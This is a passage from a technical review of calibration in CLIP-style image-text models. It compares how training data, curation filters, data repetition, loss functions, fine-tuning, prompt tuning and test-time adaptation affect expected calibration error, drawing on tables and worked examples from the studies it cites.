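| Final logit scale | About 100 | Not in the table of settings |

Batch size does not appear in the formula for the ideal score, though it might affect how closely a real model approaches that score. Cherti and colleagues cite a bound under which the mutual information between images and captions (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is at least $\log N - L_N$, where $L_N$ is the contrastive loss with batches of $N$ pairs. A larger $N$ raises the largest value the bound can guarantee, from 10.4 at OpenAI's batch size to 11.4 at 88,064, but this does not imply better or worse calibration.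 In their tests, raising the batch size from about 32,000 to 86,000 changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points, while two identical runs differed by 0.4 points. They did not test how batch size affects confidence.

The data seem to matter more than the training recipe, at least for what the models do well. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as OpenAI's, 75.2 against 75.5 per cent. But given a caption from MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the LAION model ranks the right image among its top five 71.1 per cent of the time, against 61.1 per cent for OpenAI's. Cherti and colleagues also found that as training compute increased, OpenAI's models improved faster at naming classes, and LAION's at matching images with captions. They suspect that the way OpenAI selected its data happened to suit ImageNet, while LAION's filtering by image-text similarity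 suited matching.

That split suggests why LAION models are overconfident. A model that matches captions very well can lower its loss with sharp scores. If it is no better than OpenAI's model at classifying images, scores that sharp will be too confident for ImageNet. Cherti and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Comparing the final logit scales and the spread of similarities in the released models would be a first check.

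### Dataset curation and calibration

The closest published comparisons are in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, in which Tu and colleagues extended their earlier survey to 84 zero-shot models. They compared several training sets with the image encoder held fixed. The sets include MetaCLIP, which uses a list of concepts to select and balance image-text pairs from the web, and DFN, which filters pairs with a network trained on high-quality data. Another is CommonPool, a large collection that researchers use to compare filters. It is drawn from Common Crawl, as LAION is, and one version keeps only pairs whose image and text a CLIP model scores as similar enough.

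The table gives accuracy and ECE on a group of test sets, most of which have a distribution shift. The arrows show ECE before and after fitting a temperature on ImageNet validation images. The CommonPool subset is larger for ViT-L/14 than for ViT-B/16.

| Training data | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE | ViT-L/14 accuracy | ViT-L/14 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's WIT | 0.59 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.06 → 0.05 |
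| LAION-400M | 0.61 | 0.13 → 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.17 → 0.06 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| LAION-2B | 0.64 | 0.13 → 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.11 → 0.04 |
| DFN-2B | 0.70 | 0.12 → 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| CommonPool | 0.43 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| CommonPool, CLIP-filtered | 0.53 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

OpenAI's models and the LAION-400M models have the same encoder architectures and about the same number of training pairs. Before scaling, their ECEs differ by 8 points for ViT-B/16 and 11 points for ViT-L/14. Tu and colleagues used the same default prompts for both, so prompts can't explain the gap. After scaling, the gap shrinks to about one point, the smallest difference the rounded figures can show.

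Tu and colleagues conclude that curation improves accuracy but has a limited effect on calibration. That is fair on average, but individual effects are large and go in both directions. MetaCLIP's raw ECE is 4 points lower than LAION-400M's with one encoder and 8 points lower with the other, while filtering CommonPool with CLIP raised raw ECE by 5 points with both.

Their table also labels the main LAION sets as unfiltered, although LAION's makers kept only image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 scored as similar. The pattern is clearer when the models are grouped by whether a CLIP model chose their training pairs. Raw ECE ranges from 0.08 to 0.17 for models trained on CLIP-filtered data (LAION and the filtered CommonPool) and from 0.03 to 0.09 for those trained on WIT, MetaCLIP and plain CommonPool. DFN, which uses a different kind of learned filter, falls in between.

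LAION-2B and plain CommonPool are especially well matched for ViT-L/14. Both datasets come from Common Crawl, and both models are 72 per cent accurate, but raw ECE is 0.11 for LAION-2B and 0.03 for CommonPool. The argument about random captions predicts this gap if the filter removes pairs that would otherwise have lowered confidence. But ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the figures don't confirm that the filtered models are overconfident. The models may also differ in batch size and training length. Filtering also leaves fewer distinct pairs, so a model sees each one more often if training length stays the same.

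ViT-B/16 has a raw ECE of 0.13 with both LAION-400M and LAION-2B, so more data alone did not improve its calibration. A larger encoder alone did not help either, since ViT-L/14 is worse calibrated than ViT-B/16 when both are trained on LAION-400M. Only ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B did better, with an ECE of 0.11. The good ImageNet calibration that Vishniakov and colleagues found in large LAION-2B models may therefore have required both a large encoder and a large dataset.

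Architecture made little difference when the data stayed the same. A ConvNeXt-B trained on LAION-2B has the same accuracy as the ViT-B/16 and almost identical ECE, at 0.12 before scaling and 0.05 after. Training the ConvNeXt on LAION-Aesthetic instead, which keeps images with high scores for visual appeal, raised the ECE before scaling to 0.14 but left it at 0.05 after scaling.

As in Tu and colleagues' first survey, scaling with a single temperature removes most of the difference in calibration between datasets, but scaling does not always work. ViTamin-L, a more recent image-text model, was 79 per cent accurate in the same study, but scaling only reduced its ECE from 0.21 to 0.17.

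### How often the models saw each pair

Tu and colleagues found that the LAION-80M models were worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. These models were trained on each image-text pair far more times than other CLIP models were. For the models from Cherti and colleagues, the table shows the number of passes over the data (total pairs seen divided by distinct pairs) and the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-L/14.

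| Dataset | 3 billion seen | 13 billion seen | 34 billion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-80M | 37.5 passes, 61.1% | 162.5 passes, 64.0% | 425 passes, 64.8% |
| LAION-400M | 7.4 passes, 69.3% | 32 passes, 73.1% | 84 passes, 73.9% |
| LAION-2B | 1.3 passes, 68.9% | 5.7 passes, 73.1% | 15 passes, 75.2% |

Repeating the training data is a plausible cause of the poor calibration. Increasing the number of passes over LAION-80M from 162.5 to 425 raised ViT-L/14's accuracy by less than a percentage point and left ViT-B/32's at about 56.4 per cent. The extra passes may instead have made the models more confident about image-text pairs they had memorised.

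But repetition can't explain why OpenAI's models are better calibrated than those trained on LAION-400M. OpenAI's models made about 32 passes over WIT, and the standard LAION-400M checkpoints made about as many over their own dataset. If 32 passes were enough to cause an ECE of 0.17 in a ViT-L/14, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 should have had a similar ECE, but its ECE was 0.06.

The question is still open for LAION-80M, partly because a smaller dataset must be repeated more often to keep the total number of image-text pairs seen in training the same. Comparing LAION-80M with LAION-2B at one training length therefore cannot separate the effect of less variety from that of more repetition.

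Comparing the three training lengths can help test whether repetition worsens calibration. For both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, the three LAION-80M runs used the same learning rate and warm-up, and almost the same batch size. If repetition is to blame, ECE should rise as the number of passes increases from 37.5 to 162.5 to 425, although longer training might also raise it. If the models with 37.5 passes are already as badly calibrated as the rest, repetition is a weak explanation, because OpenAI's models saw each pair nearly as often. The ViT-B/32 runs are less suitable for this test because the longest used a much larger batch and twice the learning rate.

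### Controlled experiments on accuracy

Researchers have already separated the effect of training data from that of the training recipe in studies of why CLIP's accuracy holds up under distribution shift. Those experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, so a calibration study could follow their design, but their results are not evidence about calibration.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness* used the recovered Flickr text to train ResNet-50 models on the same images in two ways, either on image-text pairs with CLIP's contrastive loss or on class labels. It then compared the models' accuracy on shifted images, given their accuracy on ImageNet. The contrastive models followed roughly the same trend as the classifiers, and neither group approached the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but did not change the trend.

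Another experiment kept web images but removed most of the language. The researchers trained an encoder with SimCLR on the YFCC-15M images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9 per cent for CLIP trained on YFCC-15M, and was about as robust as CLIP. Across the experiments, robustness changed with the training images but not with the loss.

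In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied the data source by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six collections, including YFCC, LAION, pictures from Reddit and stock photographs from Shutterstock. The best source depended on the test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit on ObjectNet, while on ImageNet-V2 all six followed the same trend.

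To control for dataset size, one experiment trained CLIP on 7.5 million YFCC pairs mixed with 7.5 million from LAION, and compared it with models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. The mixture's robustness fell between the two. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same robustness trend as the smaller mixture, so adding a second source diluted the robustness of the better one. Averaging the logits of two models trained separately on YFCC and LAION also gave the same trend as training one model on the mixture.

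A calibration study could use the same design, but it could not assume the same answer. A change in the loss may double the logits without changing any predicted class, which would clearly change the ECE but not these results. Similarly, averaging two models' logits tends to lower confidence where the models disagree, but mixing their training data might not.

### Loss functions and regularisation

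SigLIP's sigmoid loss, which scores each image-caption pair separately, is the best-known change to CLIP's recipe. In a batch of $N$ pairs, each image has one true caption and $N-1$ false ones, so the odds that a randomly chosen pairing is true are 1 to $N-1$. After seeing the image and the caption, the odds become $r(x,t)/(N-1)$, which makes the ideal score

$$\log r(x,t) - \log(N-1) .$$

This differs from CLIP's ideal score only by a constant, which cancels in a softmax over class prompts. With $N = 32{,}768$, a pairing with a ratio of 1,000 has a 3 per cent chance of being true. But if the other class prompt has a ratio of 10, the softmax still gives the first class 0.99. Tang and Jacob's expectation that a sigmoid loss flattens class probabilities therefore doesn't follow from scoring each pair separately, though real models could still produce flatter probabilities.

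The measured differences are small. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation*, the large SigLIP model had an ECE of 0.07 before scaling and 0.04 after, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. SigLIP was also trained on a different dataset, so these differences can't be attributed to the loss alone.

Label smoothing has a much more predictable effect. With $K$ classes and smoothing $\varepsilon$, the target for the true class is $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$, and each other class gets $\varepsilon/K$. If the true probability of the predicted class is $q$, the ideal output for a network trained this way is

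$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q + \frac{\varepsilon}{K} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, a prediction that is certain to be right gets a confidence of 0.90, and one with a 50% chance of being right gets 0.45. On average, the model is underconfident by about a tenth of its accuracy.

Modern supervised recipes often include label smoothing. Cherti and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for every encoder they fine-tuned on ImageNet, along with heavy image augmentation and random layer skipping. The ConvNeXt-B that Hekler and colleagues tested was 86.2 per cent accurate, so the same smoothing should by itself make it underconfident by 8.6 points. They measured an ECE of 9.4 per cent, mostly from underconfidence. The match may be partly luck, because Pinto and colleagues found a much lower ECE for a ConvNeXt of that size, and overfitting can cancel some of the effect. But it shows that a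 common smoothing setting is strong enough to produce the underconfidence of recent classifiers, without any contribution from their data or architecture.

Mixup also tends to lower confidence. It trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, so a blend of 70 per cent dog and 30 per cent car has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. If the proportions are uniformly random, the larger target averages 0.75. The network is therefore trained much less often to give probabilities near 1, although its confidence on unblended test images depends on how well it distinguishes them from blends. Some modern recipes omit mixup, including the one Cherti and colleagues used for ImageNet fine-tuning.

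At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that SAM also favours predictions with higher entropy, meaning probabilities spread more evenly over the classes. They report that SAM lowers calibration error on several datasets, including ImageNet, and that their variant, CSAM, lowers it further.

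*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) links calibration more directly to sharpness, the curvature of the loss. In experiments on small vision tasks, ECE closely followed sharpness throughout training. The paper's mathematical explanation is that both depend on margins, which measure how far the true class's score is above those of other classes. Interventions on sharpness also changed calibration, but the improvements were more reliable on the training data, which provides weaker evidence about calibration on new images.

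Reducing confidence improves calibration only if a model is overconfident, so SAM could help an overconfident classifier but harm one that label smoothing has already made underconfident. The result of comparing CLIP with "supervised training" therefore depends partly on which of these techniques were used to train the classifier. Their effects can be as large as the differences that researchers attribute to web data.

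### An experiment that would separate the causes

To measure the effect of data, researchers would have to keep the architecture, training schedule and number of pairs seen fixed, and change only the dataset. Suitable models already exist for testing dataset size. Cherti and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on LAION-80M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B for 3 billion pairs each, with the same batch size of 88,064, learning rate and warm-up. They also checked that LAION-400M is comparable to a subset of LAION-2B of the same size. A ViT-B/32 trained on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B had nearly the same accuracy as one trained on LAION-400M. Researchers would only need to measure the three models' calibration, then use the longer runs to study repetition.

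Testing the effect of the data's source would require new training runs. OpenAI's WIT is private, so the comparison would have to use public collections, each cut to the same number of image-text pairs, with and without a CLIP filter. Each combination would need several runs, because chance differences between runs may be as large as some of the effects. Besides ECE, researchers should record the signed confidence gap, the final logit scale and the ECE after temperature scaling. If the source affects only sharpness, the models' ECEs will differ before temperature scaling but not after. A difference that remains after scaling would be better evidence that training on some web data gives a model more reliable probabilities.

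Measuring the effect of the loss requires keeping the images fixed and varying the training method. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* includes a nearly ideal pair of models for this. On the same ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's loss on captions made only from class names reached 50.5 per cent accuracy, and one trained on the labels reached 48.7 per cent. Because the two had the same images and class information and almost the same accuracy, a large difference in their calibration would have to come from the training method.

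## Does the benefit of pretraining survive fine-tuning and other adaptation?

People usually adapt a pretrained model to their own task before using it. They may retrain all its weights on labelled images, learn better prompts from a few examples, or adjust the model while it classifies test images. All three methods change the scores that determine the model's confidence, so a model that was well calibrated after pretraining may not stay that way, and training on labels might make a badly calibrated model well calibrated.

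In 2019, before CLIP, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika claimed in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pretraining helps. Tu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that pretraining can improve calibration. Larger studies have since tested the claim under distribution shift.

### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, each with a natural shift between training and test images (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025).

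| Dataset | Task | What changes in the shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Living17, Entity30 | 17 or 30 broad classes of photograph | Subtypes within each class |
| iWildCam | 182 classes of camera-trap photograph | Location |
| DomainNet | 345 classes of object | Photographs give way to clip art, paintings, sketches and other drawings |
| Camelyon17 | Two classes of tissue image | Hospital and staining |
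| Chest X-rays | Healthy or diseased | Scanner, population and disease rate |
| Retinal images | Five grades of eye disease | Equipment, country and disease rate |
| Mammograms | Four levels of breast density | Scanner |

The researchers trained some classifiers from random weights, using six architectures, including ResNet-50, ViT-B and a small ConvNeXt. Others started from the image encoders of large pretrained foundation models: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, plus BioMedCLIP for the medical tasks. DINOv2 and MAE learned from images alone. The researchers combined five training losses with ten methods of correcting confidence after training, and measured ECE and the Brier score.

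The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift with every correction method the researchers used. Their advantage was largest on the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, but it appeared in ECE too. A further test showed that the advantage came from pretraining, not from the pretrained models' larger size.

The results from Roschewitz and colleagues are good evidence that pretraining still helps after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about CLIP. They average over four or five pretrained encoders, two of which were trained without captions, so the advantage can't be credited to web image-text pairs. The comparison group had no pretraining. Comparing CLIP with an ImageNet classifier would require fine-tuning both encoders in the same way on the same task. CLIP's web data probably also overlapped with DomainNet's sketches and paintings.

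### Buying calibration under shift with underconfidence

Two of the training losses in the study, label smoothing and entropy regularisation, deliberately hold confidence down. Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the usual loss, so training favours more evenly spread probabilities:

$$L = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

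Roschewitz and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and used smoothing of 0.05. For models trained from scratch and left uncorrected, combining the two techniques gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. On Living17 and Entity30, it halved the ECE compared with ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. With pretrained encoders, the combination was best under shift on six of the eight datasets.

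The two techniques often worsened calibration on unshifted images, as one would expect if they simply made the models underconfident. When the researchers corrected confidence after training, no loss consistently beat the ordinary one, so they conclude that these losses are unnecessary when such a correction is possible.

The best later correction works in a similar way. Before fitting a temperature, the researchers added unlabelled images of textures, such as fabric patterns, to the labelled task images. They used about one texture for every ten task images and gave each texture a target of equal probability for every class. Although the textures were unrelated to X-rays or animals, adding them improved calibration under shift for both fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch.

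A two-class example shows why this can work. Suppose a model has the same lead for its top class on every image and is right on 90 per cent of the task images. A temperature fitted on those images alone gives a confidence of 0.90. With one texture for every ten task images, the average target for the top class becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 0.90 + 1 \times 0.50}{11} = 0.864 ,$$

so the fitted confidence falls to 0.864. If shift lowers accuracy to 80 per cent, the model is overconfident by 6.4 points instead of 10. On unshifted images, it is now underconfident by 3.6 points. Real models will usually be less confident on textures than on task images, which changes the numbers but not the direction.

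Roschewitz and colleagues averaged groups of three classifiers, which improved calibration on both shifted and unshifted images. Correcting each member before averaging worked best on shifted images, while correcting the average worked better on unshifted ones. The advice about textures reverses for these averages, because using textures often made their calibration worse. Averaging had already made the predictions less confident, so the textures may have lowered confidence too far. The best results came from averages of fine-tuned foundation models, each corrected with its own ordinary temperature.

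### Model size and the amount of pretraining data

The choice of pretrained model also matters. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) took 100 pretrained models, almost all trained on versions of ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on collections such as PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object. For each collection, they held back one style or source, trained on the others, and measured raw ECE on the held-back images.

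Larger models and models with more pretraining data tended to have lower ECE on the held-out images. ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. MLP-Mixer and the old convolutional family VGG were exceptions.

This need not conflict with the finding by Minderer and colleagues that pretraining BiT on up to 300 million images left its calibration essentially unchanged. They tested on ordinary ImageNet images after fitting a temperature, whereas Naganuma and colleagues measured uncorrected confidence under shift. In that setting, a model can have a lower ECE simply because its accuracy drops less. Accuracies from one set of Naganuma and colleagues' runs on PACS, with art as the held-out style, show how much this could matter.

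| Model | Accuracy on familiar styles (%) | Accuracy on art (%) | Overconfidence on art if mean confidence were 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.5 | 82.8 | 12.2 points |
| ResNet-152 | 96.5 | 89.2 | 5.8 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 1.5 points |

The last column is an illustration, since the models' actual mean confidences would differ. It shows that larger models could have much lower ECE even if their confidence is no better at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. The lower ECE still helps anyone who uses the raw probabilities on unfamiliar images.

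The effect of pretraining data is also less certain than the effect of model size. The pretraining sets ranged from 1.4 million to 14 million images, but the larger sets also had 12,000 or more classes instead of 1,000, so more varied labels could explain part of the improvement. The training recipe also mattered. Newer recipes that raised ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably improve its ECE after fine-tuning, and neither did extra data augmentation for EfficientNet. The study's appendices are inconsistent about weight decay, a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning. A stronger penalty improves ECE according to one appendix, but another reports no clear trend.

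Naganuma and colleagues excluded models trained on LAION because its web images might include some like those in the test sets. They tested three of OpenAI's CLIP models, but only zero-shot. These were about as accurate as the other models, and their calibration got worse as the image encoder grew from 38 million parameters (ResNet-50) to 56 million (ResNet-101) and 88 million (ViT-B/32). Three models are weak evidence for a trend, particularly as the largest was also the only transformer, though Galil and colleagues found the same tendency among nine zero-shot CLIP models. Naganuma and colleagues did not fine-tune CLIP, so the contrast with their fine-tuned models doesn't show that fine-tuning reverses the effect of size.

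### CLIP after fine-tuning on ImageNet

Tu and colleagues included fine-tuned CLIP models in their 2023 survey, but they contradict themselves about the results. Their heading describes a trade-off between calibration and classification, but in the sentence beneath it they write that fine-tuned models tend to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error, which would be an improvement on both.

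The word "lower" is almost certainly a mistake for "higher". The same passage contrasts CLIP with other groups of models that show no trade-off, then mentions, in what seems to be an exception, that some fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot versions. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, the same researchers' extended study, confirms this. It covers 44 fine-tuned models instead of 32 and reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy but also raised calibration error on every test set. It says that only a "few" fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot versions.

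Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet usually makes it more accurate but worse calibrated. Part of the extra calibration error may be underconfidence, since some of these models were trained with label smoothing. But overall under- or overconfidence can't explain all of it, because the zero-shot models were still better calibrated after a temperature was fitted to each model separately. Intermediate fine-tuning on a larger set of 12,000 ImageNet classes didn't improve calibration either, although it made the models better at detecting images from unknown classes.

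The method of fine-tuning makes a large difference. In the extended study, the researchers adapted four of OpenAI's CLIP models in several other ways.

| Method | How it adapts CLIP | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | Trains both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss, using class prompts as captions | Error rises and remains after temperature scaling |
| LP-FT | Trains a new last layer first, then the whole image encoder | Error rises slightly; a temperature removes the increase |
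| WiSE-FT | Averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models | Error rises slightly; a temperature removes the increase |
| CoOp, PromptSRC | Learn prompts and leave the encoder weights fixed | Calibration stays good |
| Tip-Adapter | Compares each image with stored labelled examples | Calibration stays good |

FLYP is the most informative case because it keeps the text encoder and contrastive loss that distinguish CLIP from an ordinary classifier, yet it still loses much of CLIP's calibration. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss is therefore not enough to preserve calibration. The three methods that did preserve it leave the pretrained weights unchanged, which suggests that calibration depends on how far the model moves from its pretrained state. The study doesn't test this directly, for example by measuring how much the weights or features changed.

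Hekler and colleagues found that architectures fine-tuned on medical images ranked differently by calibration than they did on ImageNet, so results from fine-tuning on ImageNet may not hold for other tasks.

### Learning prompts from a few examples

CoOp and similar methods replace the words "a photo of a" with a short series of learned vectors, which go into the text encoder followed by the class name. Training adjusts these vectors to make the class prompts fit the labelled images, while both encoders stay fixed. The same vectors can precede any other class name, so the model can still classify images from classes that were not in the tuning data.

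After prompt tuning, calibration depends on whether the test images come from the classes used for tuning. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that tuned models are underconfident on those classes and overconfident on new ones. The extended study by Tu and colleagues measured CoOp on ImageNet. If the model was tuned on the same ImageNet classes, that result would not show whether it is overconfident on new ones.

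The proposed explanation is that tuning changes the margin, the lead of one class's logit over its nearest rival. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Tuning shrinks the leads on familiar classes, where the model is usually right, and inflates them on new classes, where it is more often wrong, so a single temperature can't correct both.

The proposed remedy adds two terms to the usual loss during tuning. The first uses the margin of each training image, with the true class as the reference:

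$$m_i = z_{i,y_i} - \max_{j \neq y_i} z_{i,j} .$$

For a batch of $B$ images, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} m_i + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(m_1, \dots, m_B) .$$

The first part favours large margins, which counters underconfidence on the tuned classes. The second part penalises uneven margins. For example, a batch of four images with margins of 1, 2, 3 and 6 has the same mean margin as a batch of four with margins of 3, but its variance is 3.5 instead of zero. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the extra loss is 0.5 for the first batch and −3 for the second, so training favours the even margins.

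Used alone, the margin term can make calibration on new classes worse. Prompts that produce large leads will also produce them when the leading class is wrong. The second term therefore keeps the class vectors from the text encoder close, as a group, to those of the original CLIP. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the original class vectors, and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\Sigma$ those of the tuned ones, the term is

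$$L_{\text{moment}} = \lVert \tilde\mu - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde\Sigma - \Sigma \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the last part adds up the squared differences between the two covariance matrices. Individual class vectors can still move, provided that their centre and spread stay about the same.

This constraint is loose because two classes could exchange vectors without changing either moment, and only the ordinary loss would prevent that. The term also uses only the classes seen in tuning. It can still help with new classes because all classes share the learned part of the prompt, so limiting that part's effect on the tuning classes' names should limit its effect on other names. But it doesn't guarantee this for any particular new class.

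*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* tested the method with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on 11 datasets, using 16 labelled images per class. It reports lower ECE than competing calibration methods on both tuned and new classes, across seven ways of learning prompts and without losing accuracy. With CoOp, the gains were most notable on textures, satellite images and food for tuned classes, and on aircraft and cars for new classes. The method's two terms seem to have different effects. When the margin term was added alone, many errors on new classes still had high confidence, and the moment term moved errors out of the high-confidence range.

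### Adapting to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation uses no labels. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), for example, makes many randomly altered copies of a single test image, then adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of the average prediction over the most confident copies. This is meant to make the model's predictions for that image clear and consistent.

The trouble is that entropy contains no information about whether the answer is right. With two classes, let $\delta$ be the leading class's advantage in logits and $p$ its probability. As $\delta$ grows, the entropy changes at the rate

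$$\frac{dH}{d\delta} = -\delta \, p(1-p) ,$$

which is negative whenever the class is ahead. Lowering the entropy therefore widens the lead of whichever class is already in front. Training on labels is different. The slope of the NLL is $-(1-p)$ if the leading class is right and $+p$ if it is wrong, so lowering the NLL widens correct leads and narrows incorrect ones.

A model that predicts probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three classes on every image, and is right 70 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated. If its predictions all change to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 while its accuracy stays the same, their entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.39 and the model becomes overconfident by 20 percentage points.

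*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* isolates this effect in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A by comparing zero-shot and adapted predictions only on images whose predicted class stayed the same. Accuracy on these images can't have changed, so any change in calibration comes from confidence. The adaptation methods TPS and DPE adjust the vectors that represent the classes, while TDA stores features of earlier test images and uses them to refine later predictions.

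| Method | Images with the same prediction (%) | Change in mean confidence (points) | Change in entropy | Change in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9 | +12.9 | −0.50 | +10.5 |
| TPS | 65.9 | +29.7 | −1.28 | +20.3 |
| TDA | 89.9 | +8.8 | −0.35 | +8.6 |
| DPE | 61.2 | +29.5 | −1.21 | +19.2 |

For most of the test set, adaptation raised confidence by 9 to 30 points without correcting any predictions. Across datasets and methods, larger falls in entropy went with larger rises in ECE, but this relationship didn't hold among images whose entropy hadn't fallen. ImageNet-A is a difficult test, and the increases may be smaller on easier images, as TPT's was with SigLIP on ImageNet.

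For TPS and DPE, ECE rose about 10 points less than confidence did. If the zero-shot model had been overconfident in every bin, ECE would have risen at least as much as confidence, so the model must have been underconfident on some of these images. This is plausible because predictions that stay the same after a large adjustment are more likely to be right than the average prediction. Some of the added confidence was therefore justified, but far from all of it.

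### Restoring the zero-shot entropy

An earlier correction, SaLS, rescales the adapted logits so that their range (the largest minus the smallest) matches the zero-shot model's. But confidence also depends on the logits in between. Logits of 10, 9 and 0 have the same range as logits of 10, 1 and 0, but the first set gives a confidence of 0.73 and the second more than 0.99.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* proposes matching the entropy instead, since it depends on all the probabilities. The method, called ZAEC, treats each test image separately:

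1. Compute the zero-shot prediction and the adapted prediction, and the entropy of each.
2. If the adapted entropy is at least as high as the zero-shot entropy, leave the adapted prediction alone.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest temperature above 1 that raises the adapted entropy to the zero-shot level.
4. Apply that temperature to the adapted prediction.

Entropy rises steadily with temperature, so a simple search finds the right temperature without labels. Like any temperature scaling, this method keeps the accuracy gained from adaptation.

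Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives an image probabilities of 0.50 for wolf, 0.40 for husky and 0.10 for fox, with an entropy of 0.94. After adaptation, the probabilities are 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.38. A temperature of about 2.8 brings the entropy back to 0.94 and gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. The prediction is still husky, but its confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

Across 15 datasets and five adaptation methods, ViT-B/16 had a lower average ECE with ZAEC than with SaLS or ordinary temperature scaling. ZAEC's weakness is that it assumes adaptation never justifies more certainty. If the image really shows a husky, ZAEC keeps the corrected label but removes most of the confidence that adaptation added. It also never sharpens a prediction, so it brings back any underconfidence the zero-shot model had, such as on some of the ImageNet-A images.
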